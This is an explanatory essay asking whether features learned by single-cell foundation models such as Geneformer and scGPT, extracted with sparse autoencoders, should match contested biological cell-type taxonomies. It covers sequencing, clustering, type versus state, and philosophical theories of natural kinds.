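# Should we expect a model's learned concepts to match contested scientific taxonomies? The case of cell types

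## Cells, gene expression and what a feature is

Biologists sort the body's cells into named types, such as neurons, B cells and T cells. In recent years, computer scientists have trained neural networks on the gene activity of millions of single cells, and these networks form their own internal groupings. Researchers can now extract those groupings and compare them with the biologists' types. Whether we should expect the two to match is an open question, and it bears on the wider question of whether AI systems and people divide up the world in the same way.

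T cells are white blood cells, and immunologists divide most of them by whether they carry the protein CD4 or CD8 on their surface. CD4 T cells mostly coordinate other immune cells, while CD8 T cells mostly kill infected ones. Suppose a researcher looks inside a trained network and finds a feature, a piece of internal activity that seems to stand for one concept, which is active in some CD4 T cells and some CD8 T cells and inactive in the rest. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) sorted immune cells under seven expert labels, with one for CD4 T cells, another for CD8 T cells, and none that combined some of each. The mismatch between the feature and these labels raises the question of whether the network is wrong, the list is wrong, or neither is.

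The case is invented, but the biology behind it is ordinary. *SLAMF7 and IL-6R define distinct cytotoxic versus helper memory CD8+ T cells* compared gene activity in several kinds of CD4 and CD8 memory T cell and found that each CD8 kind strongly resembled its CD4 counterpart. CD4 and CD8 T cells also change in similar ways when they activate to fight an infection. In a worked example in *Mining, visualizing and comparing multidimensional biomolecular data using the Genomics Data Miner*, the activity of 73 genes moved in the same direction in both, and that of 22 moved in only one. In *A Gene-Program Architecture of Mouse T cells*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the gene activity of about 800,000 mouse T cells into 200 recurring programs and found shared programs that discrete labels do not represent.

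So the feature could be tracking something real about the cells or a technical effect introduced by the laboratory, since the features in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* carry technical signals as well as biological ones.

### From one genome to a table of counts

Nearly every cell in a person's body carries the same genome. A neuron and a T cell differ because they use different parts of it. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and for most familiar genes it then builds a protein from the copy. A gene expression profile lists the number of RNA copies of each gene counted in one cell.

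The profile reflects what the cell is doing at that moment as well as what kind of cell it is. Biologists therefore distinguish a cell's type, which lasts, from its state, a condition it can enter and leave, such as dividing or being activated. The distinction is not always clear. For example, *On cell types and cell states*, an introductory blog post, treats it as unsettled whether a T cell that activates against an infection belongs in a catalogue of types.

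Single-cell RNA sequencing produces these profiles for thousands of cells at once. In one common method, a device traps each cell in a tiny droplet with a bead. The bead carries strands of DNA that all share one barcode, and each strand also has its own second tag. The cell bursts, its RNA sticks to the strands, and an enzyme copies the RNA into DNA with both tags attached. Researchers can then pool the material from all the cells and sequence it together. They use the barcode to identify which cell a molecule came from, and the second tag to avoid counting the same molecule twice.

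What comes out is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. One of the two tables that Claye and colleagues used, Tabula Sapiens Immune, has 592,317 cells and 61,759 genes, or about 37 billion entries. An invented corner of such a table might look like this:

| Cell | Expert label | CD4 | CD8A | GZMB | ACTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD4 T cell | 0 | 0 | 6 | 41 |
| 2 | CD8 T cell | 0 | 2 | 8 | 37 |
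| 3 | CD4 T cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

GZMB is the gene for granzyme B, a protein that killer cells use to kill their targets. ACTB is a gene that almost every cell uses heavily. Cells 1 and 2 have different labels, but both seem equipped to kill.

Most entries in a real table are zeros. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) assembled data on about 104 million human cells and found that 93% of them had at most 4,096 detected genes out of 20,271. In those cells, at least about 80% of the entries are zero. Some of these zeros are true because the cell was not using the gene, while others are misses because the method catches only part of the RNA. In the same group's 2021 collection, 93% of cells had at most 2,048 detected genes. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to better sequencing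 technology, which suggests that many of the earlier zeros were misses.

Cell 1 in the table is a CD4 T cell with a CD4 count of zero. This is not necessarily a mistake, because immunologists usually assign the label by the protein on the cell's surface, while the table counts RNA. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* that RNA and protein levels often correlate poorly, and that a protein can outlast the RNA that produced it. A network that receives only RNA counts may therefore lack the information the expert used to assign the label.

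### The Cell Ontology

Tan and colleagues maintain the Cell Ontology, the field's expert list of cell types. It first appeared in 2004, and the December 2025 release has 3,228 terms. Each term has an identifier and a written definition, and "is a" links connect it to broader terms, as in "a CD8 T cell is a T cell". Most definitions rest on classical criteria such as structure, function and location. Definitions of immune cells have long relied mainly on the surface proteins that laboratories use to isolate them. CELLxGENE, the largest consistently labelled public collection of single-cell data, requires a Cell Ontology term for the cell types in every dataset. Its page on human T cells uses more than 60 terms for kinds of T cell.

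Two properties of this list matter for the opening case. First, a term can have several parents. One type of cell in the lung's air sacs, for instance, is classed both as an alveolar epithelial cell (by place) and as a cuboidal epithelial cell (by shape). The format also allows a class that includes some CD4 and some CD8 T cells, so the absence of such a class from a flat set of seven labels is weak evidence against the feature. Second, the list is still growing, and its editors have added over 1,000 cell types since 2019.

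The labels on individual cells are even looser. Claye and colleagues used seven labels, including both "monocyte" and "classical monocyte", although every classical monocyte is a monocyte. CELLxGENE deliberately allows this overlap so that unsure annotators can use the broader term. Some disagreements between a network and the labels will therefore result from an annotator's caution.

### How a network learns from cells

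A single-cell foundation model is a neural network that learns from millions of expression profiles, usually by filling in parts that its trainers have hidden. Much of the work on features concerns two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT.

Geneformer takes in each cell as a ranked list of genes. Chen and colleagues divide each gene's count by its typical count in the cells where it appears, then sort the genes by the result. Suppose the typical count is 50 for ACTB and 3 for GZMB. In cell 1 above, ACTB scores 41/50, or 0.82, and GZMB scores 6/3, or 2, so GZMB goes to the top. This scaling lowers the rank of genes that every cell uses and raises the rank of genes that distinguish cells. During training, the software hides 15% of the genes in each list, and the network predicts each missing gene from a vocabulary of 20,271. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the right answers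 more likely.

scGPT keeps more of the amounts. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, describe how it sorts a cell's expression values into 50 equal-width bins and represents each gene by its identity and its bin together. The network predicts the bins of hidden genes, along with a summary of the whole cell, and then predicts the bins again with the help of the summary. (The review *Single-cell foundation models* groups scGPT with networks that predict genes one after another, because a special mask fixes the order of the predictions.) Its largest version learned from 33 million human cells.

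Neither network receives cell type names at this stage. Either may still learn something like cell types, because in effect identifying a cell as a T cell helps a network fill the gaps. But training also favours any other information that helps, including whether the cell is dividing, how stressed it is, and which machine processed it.

How much the networks learn this way is in dispute. Kedzierska and colleagues tested scGPT and the original Geneformer without further training, and found that both separated known cell types less well than a simple selection of the 2,000 most variable genes. Without its cell summary, scGPT predicted roughly the average bin regardless of the true value. Chen and colleagues, who develop Geneformer, report better results for a much larger version. It separated 159 combinations of tissue and cell type more accurately than the original data did, even when the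 data were limited to variable genes. These findings can both be true because the versions and tests were different. When a feature doesn't match a cell type, one possible reason is that the network was poorly trained.

The network represents each gene in the list as a row of numbers, 1,152 in the largest Geneformer and 512 in scGPT. Each layer updates every gene's row using the other genes in the cell, so the row for GZMB differs between cells. The numbers after a given layer are the network's activations. A cell embedding is a single row that represents the whole cell. For the original Geneformer, it is the average of the rows for all the genes. The newer Geneformer and scGPT add a special marker to the list, and the marker's row serves as the cell embedding.

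### Features as directions

Each of the 1,152 numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that might each stand for one concept. If the activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,152 dimensions, a direction is a fixed set of weights on those coordinates, and the feature's strength is how far the point lies along that direction. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports using combinations of such features in another network, AIDO.Cell, to push CD4 T cells towards a CD8 profile, so directions can affect what a network computes as well as describe it.

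A space with 1,152 dimensions has room for only 1,152 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, with little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers train it on the activations of the first. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, and Claye and colleagues all use the "top-k" kind, which takes two steps. The first encodes an activation x:

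z = TopK( E(x − μ) + b )

Here μ is the average activation, E is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned offset. Together they give one score per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second step decodes:

x̂ = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length one, and the m directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, the offset and the directions to bring the rebuilt x̂ as close as possible to x.

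Suppose a toy model has three dimensions, four features and k = 2, with μ and b set to zero. The feature directions are d₁ = (1, 0, 0) for "CD4", d₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "CD8", d₃ = (0, 0, 1) for "equipped to kill", and d₄ = (0.6, −0.8, 0) for something else. For simplicity, each feature's score is the activation's component along its direction. A CD4 cell with x = (2, 0.1, 3) then scores 2, 0.1, 3 and 1.12. The 1.12 is interference, because the fourth feature has nothing to do with this cell but its direction overlaps with the first. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2, and the decoder returns (2, 0, 3), which is close to the original activation. A CD8 cell with x = (0.1, 2, 3) scores 0.1, 2, 3 and −1.54, and the decoder returns (0, 2, 3).

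The third feature is active in both cells, as in the opening case. This isn't a fault, because training rewards the SAE for reconstructing its input well from few parts, and one "equipped to kill" direction that serves both kinds of T cell does this more efficiently than two separate ones. The SAE doesn't use the cell-type labels in training, and a person has to work out the name "equipped to kill" afterwards from the genes and cells that activate the feature.

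Real dictionaries are larger. For each layer of Geneformer, Kendiukhov trained 4,608 features with k = 32. Their directions are close to right angles, with an average overlap (absolute cosine) of 0.033 to 0.040, but random directions in a space that size would be nearly as close, averaging about 0.024. Kendiukhov also counts 82,525 working features and concludes that Geneformer packs in more than seventy times as many concepts as a layer has dimensions. That total combines separate dictionaries for 18 layers, and Kendiukhov chose to give each dictionary four times as many entries as its layer has dimensions. The number of features in an SAE is largely a setting, so it should not be read as the number of concepts in the network.

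Studies also differ in what they train the SAE on. Claye and colleagues used cell embeddings, so each of their features is either active in a cell or not. Kendiukhov used the activations at every gene, about 2,000 per cell. Each of those features is active at particular genes, so one has to average its activations over each cell before saying that it is active "in CD8 T cells".

### Why alignment researchers are interested

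The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The first is that, for most systems in the world, a summary far smaller than a full description contains the information that matters at a distance. The second is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts.

This matters in practice to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the hypothesis holds, someone checking whether a system is deceiving its users can hope to find something close to the human concept of deception inside it. Otherwise, a feature might match the human concept on every example tested but differ from it on the next.

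The idea is hard to test on language models, because they learn from human writing and could have copied our concepts from it. Geneformer and scGPT learn from RNA counts with no cell-type names attached, so a match with experts' categories would be harder to attribute to copying. But people still chose the cells. Chen and colleagues, for example, let no tissue make up more than a quarter of the collection and left out cancer cells.

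## How biologists sort cells into types and where they disagree

Whether a network's features match the experts' cell types depends partly on how settled those types are. Biologists have no agreed definition of a cell type. They use several criteria, which mostly produce the same broad groups, such as neurons and muscle cells, but often divide those groups into finer types differently.

### The criteria in use

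Biologists have tended to sort cells by what their instruments could measure, as *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data* points out. The first microscopists could see a cell's shape and location, so they sorted by those, and function soon became a criterion too. Immunologists came to define cell types by their surface proteins once machines could sort cells by them, and sequencing has now added gene activity. Biologists also sort cells by their history, either developmental (the series of divisions from the fertilised egg to the cell) or evolutionary (the ancestral cell type from which it evolved).

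The names of cell types reflect the mix of criteria biologists use to sort them. In the retina, for example, horizontal cells are named for their shape and position, photoreceptors for their function and Müller glia for a scientist (Domcke and Shendure, 2023, *A reference cell tree will serve science better*).

Sometimes the criteria agree very well. In a 2022 review of the field, the neuroscientist Zeng reports that separate studies of the mouse retina by anatomy, by function and by gene activity each found about 130 types of neuron. In the worm *C. elegans*, anatomists recognise 118 classes of neuron, and biologists distinguish 128 groups by gene activity. Most of these groups match an anatomical class, but some combine several classes and others cover only part of one.

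In other cases, two criteria sort the same cells differently. Striated muscle looks alike in jellyfish and vertebrates, but *New hypotheses of cell type diversity and novelty* notes that it evolved separately in the two lineages, so sorting by shape groups cells that sorting by descent would separate. Developmental origin can mislead by separating similar cells. Sea urchins make neurons from two different embryonic layers. In *C. elegans*, neurons of the IL1 and IL2 classes descend from different founder cells, yet their gene expression is practically indistinguishable, according to Domcke and Shendure.

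In many cases, sorting brain cells by gene activity gives different groups than sorting them by function. Zeng reports that the neurons that become active in a mouse's hypothalamus during a particular behaviour often belong to a range of gene-activity types. Zeng also describes a study that traced the complete axons (the long output fibres) of single neurons in the cortex. Broad subclasses of neuron sent their axons to different places, but individual neurons within a subclass also varied a great deal, and this variation did not readily follow the finer gene-activity types. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* found closely related clusters, within a single subclass, that use different neurotransmitters (the chemicals that neurons release).

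Biologists can disagree in these ways without anyone being wrong, because ancestry, wiring and gene activity are different facts about a cell. Geneformer and scGPT receive only RNA counts, so where these criteria would sort cells differently, we should expect the models' features to follow gene activity unless ancestry or wiring is also reflected in the RNA.

### From a table of counts to a list of types

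Biologists now identify most new cell types by clustering, a standard computation that groups cells by gene activity. *A curated database reveals trends in single-cell transcriptomics* (Svensson, da Veiga Beltrame and Pachter, 2020) catalogued more than 1,000 single-cell studies and found that about 90% of them used clustering.

The software first normalises the counts, because sequencing captures more RNA from some cells than from others. It rescales each cell's counts to a common total, often 10,000, so a cell with 5 copies of GZMB among 5,000 molecules and a cell with 20 copies among 20,000 both come out at 10. It then takes logarithms to stop a few very active genes from dominating.

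Next the software reduces the number of dimensions. It keeps the genes that vary most between cells, often about 2,000, and then uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of genes along which the cells differ most. Each cell becomes a point with perhaps 30 or 50 coordinates. The software then links each point to its nearest neighbours, typically 15 or 20, which turns the table into a network of cells.

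The remaining step is to find communities, which are groups of cells with many links among themselves and few to other cells. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed the Leiden algorithm to fix a defect in Louvain, an older method for finding communities. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected, and up to 16% were disconnected, meaning they consisted of pieces with no links between them. Leiden guarantees connected communities. The algorithm is not specific to biology, and *Speeding Up Reachability Queries in Public Transport Networks Using Graph Partitioning* describes it as a way to divide transport networks.

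Leiden begins with every cell in a community of its own. It moves single cells into neighbouring communities when the move raises a score, then looks for better-connected sub-communities inside each result. It then treats each sub-community as if it were one large cell and repeats the process. The usual score is modularity, which *From Louvain to Leiden* gives in this form:

H = (1/2m) Σ_c ( e_c − γ K_c² / 2m )

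Here m is the number of links in the whole network, and the sum runs over the communities c. K_c is the sum of the number of links each cell in the community has, including links to cells outside it. e_c is twice the number of links inside the community, because each link is counted from both ends. If the links were placed at random while every cell kept the same number of them, e_c would be expected to equal K_c²/2m. A community therefore scores well when it has more internal links than expected by chance.

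The resolution parameter γ sets how much more densely connected than chance a community must be. *Finite-state parameter space maps for pruning partitions in modularity-based community detection* explains that the original formula fixed γ at 1, and that network researchers introduced the parameter partly because that formula had trouble identifying communities in large networks. Raising γ tends to produce more, smaller communities.

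An invented network of twelve cells shows the effect. Four are CD4 T cells, four are CD8 T cells and four are B cells, and within each set of four every cell has a link to every other. Six further links join CD4 cells to CD8 cells, and one joins a CD8 cell to a B cell. That makes 25 links, with K equal to 18, 19 and 13 for the three sets. The scores for three ways of dividing the cells are:

| γ | CD4, CD8 and B separate | All T cells together, B separate | Everything together |
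|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.378** | 0.345 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.447 | **0.468** | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.898 | **0.900** |

The same cells and links give three "types" at a resolution of 1, two at 0.8, and one at 0.1. Under the formula, two communities a and b with L links between them score better as one whenever L > γK_aK_b/2m, where γ is the resolution. For the two sets of T cells, this condition is 6 > 6.84γ, so they merge at any resolution below about 0.88. At a resolution of 5, even the four B cells score better split up.

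Biologists then name the clusters by marker genes, which are much more active in one cluster than in the others. *Cell type discovery using single-cell transcriptomics* named one cluster from the human cortex the "TESPA1-expressing MTG cortical layer 2 excitatory neuron" and defined it by three active genes and one inactive gene. *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* warns that naming clusters by hand is slow and limits reproducibility. Domcke and Shendure describe researchers googling a cluster's most distinctive genes to name it.

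How well a marker gene identifies a cell type depends on which other cells are in the comparison. Lhx1 is a well-known marker of Cajal-Retzius cells, an early-forming type of neuron. Tan and colleagues show that it distinguishes these cells far better within the hippocampus than across the whole mouse brain, where other cells also express the gene.

Clusters often match or subdivide the classical types. Tan and colleagues report that when they don't, some researchers merge or split the clusters until they fit the classical list, while others treat the clusters as the real types. Either way, a cell's label may already reflect a decision about how far to trust the clustering, which makes it an awkward standard for judging a network that learned from the same kind of data.

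### How many types are there?

Svensson and colleagues found that the number of cell types reported keeps rising with the number of cells studied. If clustering discovered types that were already there, the number should level off as studies grow. Researchers reported roughly one more type for every 150 to 200 cells in studies of up to about 1,000 cells, and closer to one for every 3,000 in studies of hundreds of thousands.

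Part of this growth is legitimate, because a larger sample catches rarer cells, but part is probably a product of the clustering method. If each cell links to its 20 nearest neighbours, adding cells brings those neighbours closer, and fewer links cross between groups that differ only slightly. Under the merging rule above, the method then separates such groups at the same resolution that used to keep them together. Svensson and colleagues do not distinguish between the two causes, but they say the pattern deserves scrutiny because researchers attach so much biological meaning to the number.

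Among the 11 most studied tissues, the exceptions were blood, bone marrow, skin and kidney, which showed no significant relationship between the number of cells and the number of types. A shortage of studies is unlikely to explain the result for blood, because the relationship held for the pancreas, which had fewer studies. Immunologists may start with a settled list of types and choose a resolution that reproduces it. If so, the stable count of types for blood cells, including the T cells of the opening case, would be better evidence of how immunologists classify cells than of how the cells differ.

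Even within one dataset, the number of clusters depends on how many cells are analysed. *A single-cell transcriptomic and anatomic atlas of mouse dorsal raphe Pet1 neurons* found 14 clusters in a small population of brainstem neurons. The study then reclustered random subsets of these cells at a fixed resolution of 0.9, and smaller subsets gave fewer clusters. The full 14 appeared only with at least 1,700 cells, and the number began to stabilise from about 2,100. Two earlier studies of the same neurons had found fewer clusters despite using higher resolutions, of 1.0 and 2.0, so resolution values are not comparable across datasets. In *Single-Cell Transcriptomes Reveal a Complex Cellular Landscape in the Middle Ear*, three samples of the same tissue gave 11, 8 and 7 clusters when clustered separately and 17 when merged.

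A 2026 analysis of fruit-fly neurons, *Stability, not goodness-of-fit, selects the number of cell types*, tested whether a statistical criterion could choose the number of types in place of the analyst. The test used T4 neurons, which detect motion and are known to come in four subtypes, each tuned to one direction. The anatomy agrees with the physiology. *A combinatorial code of transcription factors specifies subtypes of visual motion-sensing neurons* describes four layers in which their output fibres end and four orientations of their input branches.

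The analysis described each of 3,103 T4 neurons from a wiring map of the fly brain by how many synapses, or connections, it makes onto each of 85 types of partner cell, not by gene activity. It fitted statistical models with 1 to 30 groups and scored them by two standard criteria, BIC and ICL, which reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity. Both scores kept improving almost to the end of the range and were best with at least 29 groups.

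This is probably because neurons within a subtype differ. Each responds to a different part of the visual field, and its connections shift gradually with its position. A model made of compact groups can always fit this gradual variation better by adding groups, and with thousands of neurons the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for extra groups.

The paper proposes two tests instead. The first measures stability by clustering many random samples of 80% of the neurons and checking whether the groupings agree. Agreement peaked at four groups, with a perfect score across 435 pairs of samples, and the four groups put all but two of the 3,103 neurons in the right subtype. But divisions into five, six and seven groups were nearly as stable, scoring above 0.97 out of 1. The second test rules these out because each only cuts an existing group in half.

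The result depends heavily on this second test, which would be risky elsewhere. Immunologists recognise many real subtypes within CD4 T cells, and a rule against cutting an existing group in half could reject those too. The stable number of groups also depends on what is measured. When the researchers replaced the 85 partner types with 28 coarser ones, the tests supported only two groups, although a division into four still matched the true subtypes well. They plan to extend the method to gene activity, and there is some evidence that this could work for this family of cells. *Modular transcriptional programs separately define axon and dendrite connectivity* clustered developing T4 neurons and their close relatives, the T5 neurons, by gene activity and obtained eight groups of about equal size, as expected from four subtypes of each.

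Large atlases report several levels of classification rather than a single number of cell types. *Single-cell DNA methylome and 3D multi-omic atlas of the adult mouse brain* builds on a classification of 4.3 million cells into 7 divisions, 32 classes, 306 subclasses, 1,045 supertypes and 5,200 clusters. The study also measured methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that helps control which genes a cell can use, and matched its own groups of cells to 90% of the clusters. This is evidence that the clusters reflect more than noise in the RNA counts, but it doesn't establish which level should define a cell type. In contrast, *A who's who of cell types in skeletal muscle* (2026) compiled a single list of 62 types from published descriptions of lineage, function and other features. A network with a few thousand features could look far too fine-grained compared with one of these lists and too coarse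 compared with another.

### Type against state

Because a profile also reflects a cell's state, a cluster may group cells of different types that happen to be dividing.

Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, show how hard it can be to tell a type from a state. They descend from cells in the yolk sac, separately from the immune cells in the rest of the body. Zeng describes their gene activity as fairly uniform in healthy adults but much more varied during development, ageing and disease. These varieties could be different kinds of microglia, or one kind of cell responding to different surroundings. According to The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?*, some laboratories gave them names that implied fixed identities, while others described them as states. A consensus paper on naming argued against the fixed names because microglia are highly sensitive to their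 local environment. The same paper described neurons as fixed, which The Transmitter calls ironic because experience changes the gene activity of neurons too, sometimes for long periods.

Biologists most commonly distinguish a cell's type from its state by permanence. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* reports general agreement that types should be defined by properties that are invariant and mostly intrinsic to the cell. But some cells do change type. *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* notes that after an injury, club cells in a mouse's airway can turn back into basal cells, a less specialised type. As a looser guide, Zeng suggests that gene activity tends to change gradually when a cell changes state and abruptly when it changes type.

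Others distinguish type from state differently. An opinion article in The Scientist defines a type by developmental origin and current function, and treats changes in location, shape and cell-cycle phase as changes of state. By this definition, cells of the same type can differ in shape, the oldest criterion for classifying them. Domcke and Shendure classify a difference as one of state if it leaves the cell's developmental potential unchanged. *On cell types and cell states* argues that only states exist in nature, and that a type is any set of states that people find worth naming.

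Some of the difficulty comes from forcing each cell into one group. The Transmitter describes a method by Dylan Kotliar and colleagues that instead represents each cell as a mixture of gene programmes. They applied it to the visual cortex of mice that had spent time in the dark or in the light, and found programmes that depend on neural activity, both within and across cell types. Sparse autoencoders don't force each cell into one group either, so when one of their features is active in several types, a shared cell state is one of the first explanations to check.

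### Types that shade into one another

Cell types, like cell states, can differ gradually. The clearest evidence comes from Patch-seq, a technique for measuring several properties of the same neuron. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a living neuron, records its electrical behaviour and then draws out its contents to sequence the RNA. Often the researcher also reconstructs the neuron's shape.

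In Zeng's account of the results from the mouse motor cortex, the broad subclasses of neuron differ in gene activity, electrical behaviour and shape together. Within a subclass, electrical behaviour and shape change continuously with gene activity, and some types defined by gene activity also vary in electrical behaviour in ways their RNA profiles don't explain. A study of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex addressed this by defining types at a level finer than subclasses but coarser than clusters, where each kind of measurement predicts the others well.

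Some of the gradients also follow position in the tissue. One large family of excitatory neurons spans most of the depth of the cortex, and neurons at similar depths have similar gene activity. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* shows one cluster giving way gradually to the next. The neurons at the two ends are clearly different, but there is no obvious place to draw a boundary between them.

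The cells here vary along a real gradient in the brain, and the boundary drawn across it is mostly a convenience. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* proposed giving cells a probability of belonging to a type, which helps with cells near a boundary, but someone still has to decide how many types there are. The strength of a feature inside a network could directly represent a cell's position along the gradient. That feature would look like a poor match for every label in the series, even though it had captured the biology better than the labels do.

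### What each definition would count as an error

*Cell types as species* quotes the biologist Allon Klein as saying of cell types that "we know it when we see it". Several groups have tried to define them better, and the most useful way to compare their definitions is by what would count as a misclassification under each.

Zeng holds that cell types are products of evolution, that the genome encodes their identities, and that they are the body's basic functional units. She would first classify cells by gene activity, because this method covers many genes at once and scales to millions of cells, and then revise the classification using anatomy, function and development. She considers a hierarchy more meaningful than an exact number of types. Under this scheme, it would be a mistake to treat a passing state as a type or to divide clusters more finely than differences in function justify. But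 a classification that doesn't match function isn't always wrong, because Zeng allows that some functions arise from the interaction of many cells, or from experience, and should not define types.

The large brain-atlas projects work in a similar way. *A layered standards framework for integrating single-cell and spatial omics data* (2026) states the premise behind one of them, that cell types with distinct functions should be distinguishable by their gene expression. Without Zeng's allowance, the hypothalamus neurons that share a role in behaviour but not a gene-activity type would be a problem for a classification built on gene expression. The Cell Ontology is moving in the same direction. Its editors are adding types defined by reference datasets and sets of marker genes alongside the classical ones, according to Tan and colleagues.

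Arendt and colleagues proposed an evolutionary definition, quoted by Domcke and Shendure, in which a cell type is a set of cells that "change in evolution together, partially independent of other cells". A core regulatory complex, a small set of proteins and other molecules that switch on the genes characteristic of the type, allows this independence. New types arise when an ancestral type splits into two sister types with separate regulatory complexes. The characteristic error is to mistake convergent evolution for shared ancestry, as *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* warns. Classifying the striated muscle of jellyfish and vertebrates as one type would be an example.

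This definition leads to testable claims about history. The ancestors of vertebrates duplicated their whole genome early in their evolution, which left spare copies of many regulatory genes. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (2026) tested whether sister types in the brain separated before the duplication or whether the spare copies made the separation possible. It examined amphioxus, a small marine relative of vertebrates whose ancestors did not go through the duplication. If the types had separated first, the regulators that now distinguish them should already have been specialised. In general they were broadly active in amphioxus, which suggests that the duplication came first.

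Domcke and Shendure find the evolutionary definition too hard to apply. Equivalent cell types are difficult to identify in distant species, and biologists must decide which regulators belong to the core and how different two cores must be for the cell types to count as distinct. They also object to clustering, because its results vary with the technology and depth of sequencing, and an analyst can keep subdividing clusters indefinitely. They argue that sharp clusters are partly an illusion, because sequencing captures developing cells at a single moment.

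One proposal would replace the cell atlas with a tree. Researchers would record the cell divisions that follow from the fertilised egg in many individuals, measure gene activity along the way, and merge the results into a consensus tree for the species. A type would be a segment of a branch, with boundaries placed where they are most informative. A name such as "hepatocyte-A-E14-65" would identify a liver cell from a mouse embryo at day 14 that had travelled 65% of the way along its segment. Under this scheme, it would be a mistake to give cells the same identity because they look alike now if they have different origins or fates. The tree could still show two branches converging on the same gene activity, so in cases like the worm's IL1 and IL2 neurons, it would record both the different lineages and the shared gene activity.

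Domcke and Shendure acknowledge that their proposal is hard to carry out for humans, because the best lineage recorders work by editing the genome of the developing animal, and nobody can do that to people. They suggest relying instead on related species, laboratory models of embryos and the mutations that human cells naturally accumulate. The human cells that Geneformer and scGPT learned from therefore have no lineage tree of the kind they propose for the models' concepts to match.

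Another approach judges types by their use. Beau (2025), in *Studying Neural Cell Types to Understand Neural Function*, argues that neurons should be sorted into groups that share a function, whether the functions are discrete or continuous. On this view, a group that mixed functions would be an error, however similar its members' gene expression. Beau and colleagues also trained a network to identify types of neuron in the cerebellum from their electrical activity. *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type* sets a looser standard, accepting any class of cells that is explicitly defined, identifiable within a species or other group of organisms, and useful to theory. It uses a separate term, "technotype", for classes specific to one experiment.

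Whether the feature from the opening case, which is active in some CD4 and some CD8 T cells, marks a cell type depends on the definition. Suppose it tracks the equipment for killing other cells. Domcke and Shendure would call that a state, provided the equipment did not affect what the cells could later become. Under the evolutionary definition, the feature would mark a type only if the CD4 and CD8 cells that kill shared a core set of regulators and had evolved together, separately from other T cells. Under the pragmatic definition, "killer T cell" would be a type as long as someone wrote down how to recognise one and found a use for the class.

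## Natural kinds, property clusters or conventions

Biologists' definitions of a cell type conflict partly because people disagree about what makes any classification right. Philosophers discuss this in terms of natural kinds, which are groupings that exist whether or not anyone classifies by them and that support explanation and prediction. Gold is a standard example. Round green things are not a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green but have nothing else in common.

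The CD8 T cell is a good test for theories of natural kinds because several of its traits usually occur together. The CD8 protein helps the cell bind to class I molecules, which almost every cell in the body uses to display fragments of the proteins it is making. This lets a CD8 T cell detect cells that are making viral proteins, and it usually has the equipment to kill them. Like other T cells, it matured in the thymus, an organ in the chest. The theories differ about which of these traits, if any, make it a CD8 T cell.

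### Essentialism and why biologists gave it up

Essentialists hold that every natural kind has an essence, made up of essential properties. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds*, lists four conditions that essentialists often place on these properties. All members of the kind have them, and nothing else does. The kind could not have existed without them. They are intrinsic, meaning they don't depend on a member's relations to other things. And they belong to the member's microscopic structure. Electrons fit these conditions well. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, and anything with those three properties is an electron.

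Essentialism is attractive because it explains why traits occur together. If the atomic structure of gold causes both its colour and its melting point, it is no accident that a lump with one also has the other.

Immunologists once thought about cells in a similar way. Gross (2023), in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?*, describes a twentieth-century view in which a maturing cell commits irreversibly to making a particular set of specialised proteins. On this view, those proteins are the essence of the cell's type, and immunologists could detect some of them on its surface. They catalogued the surface molecules as CD, for "cluster of differentiation", hence the names CD4 and CD8.

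Essentialism had already proved hard to apply to species. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, argue that this is mainly because the members of a biological kind differ from one another by nature, not because species evolve or have vague boundaries. Biologists can't ignore the differences between two tigers, as physicists can with two electrons, because natural selection acts on those differences. If no trait belongs to every tiger, no shared essence can be causing the traits that tigers typically have.

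Some essentialists accepted the consequences. According to Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, T. E. Wilkerson concluded that real kinds are often much narrower than species, and that some may have only one member. Others replaced the inner essence with a historical one, such as descent from a particular population. Slater doubts that the historical version works for cells, tissues and organs.

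The CD8 protein is the obvious candidate for the essence of a CD8 T cell, but some natural killer cells, which are not T cells, also carry it, and immature T cells in the thymus carry both CD4 and CD8. An immunologist can narrow the definition to mature T cells with CD8 and without CD4. That definition sorts cells well, but it is what John Locke called a nominal essence, a set of observable features that people use to classify things. A real essence would also have to explain what the cells do, and the gene activity of some memory CD8 T cells resembles that of helper T cells more than that of killer T cells. An essentialist would need to find a deeper property that all CD8 T cells share and CD4 T cells lack, or conclude that CD8 T cells are not a kind.

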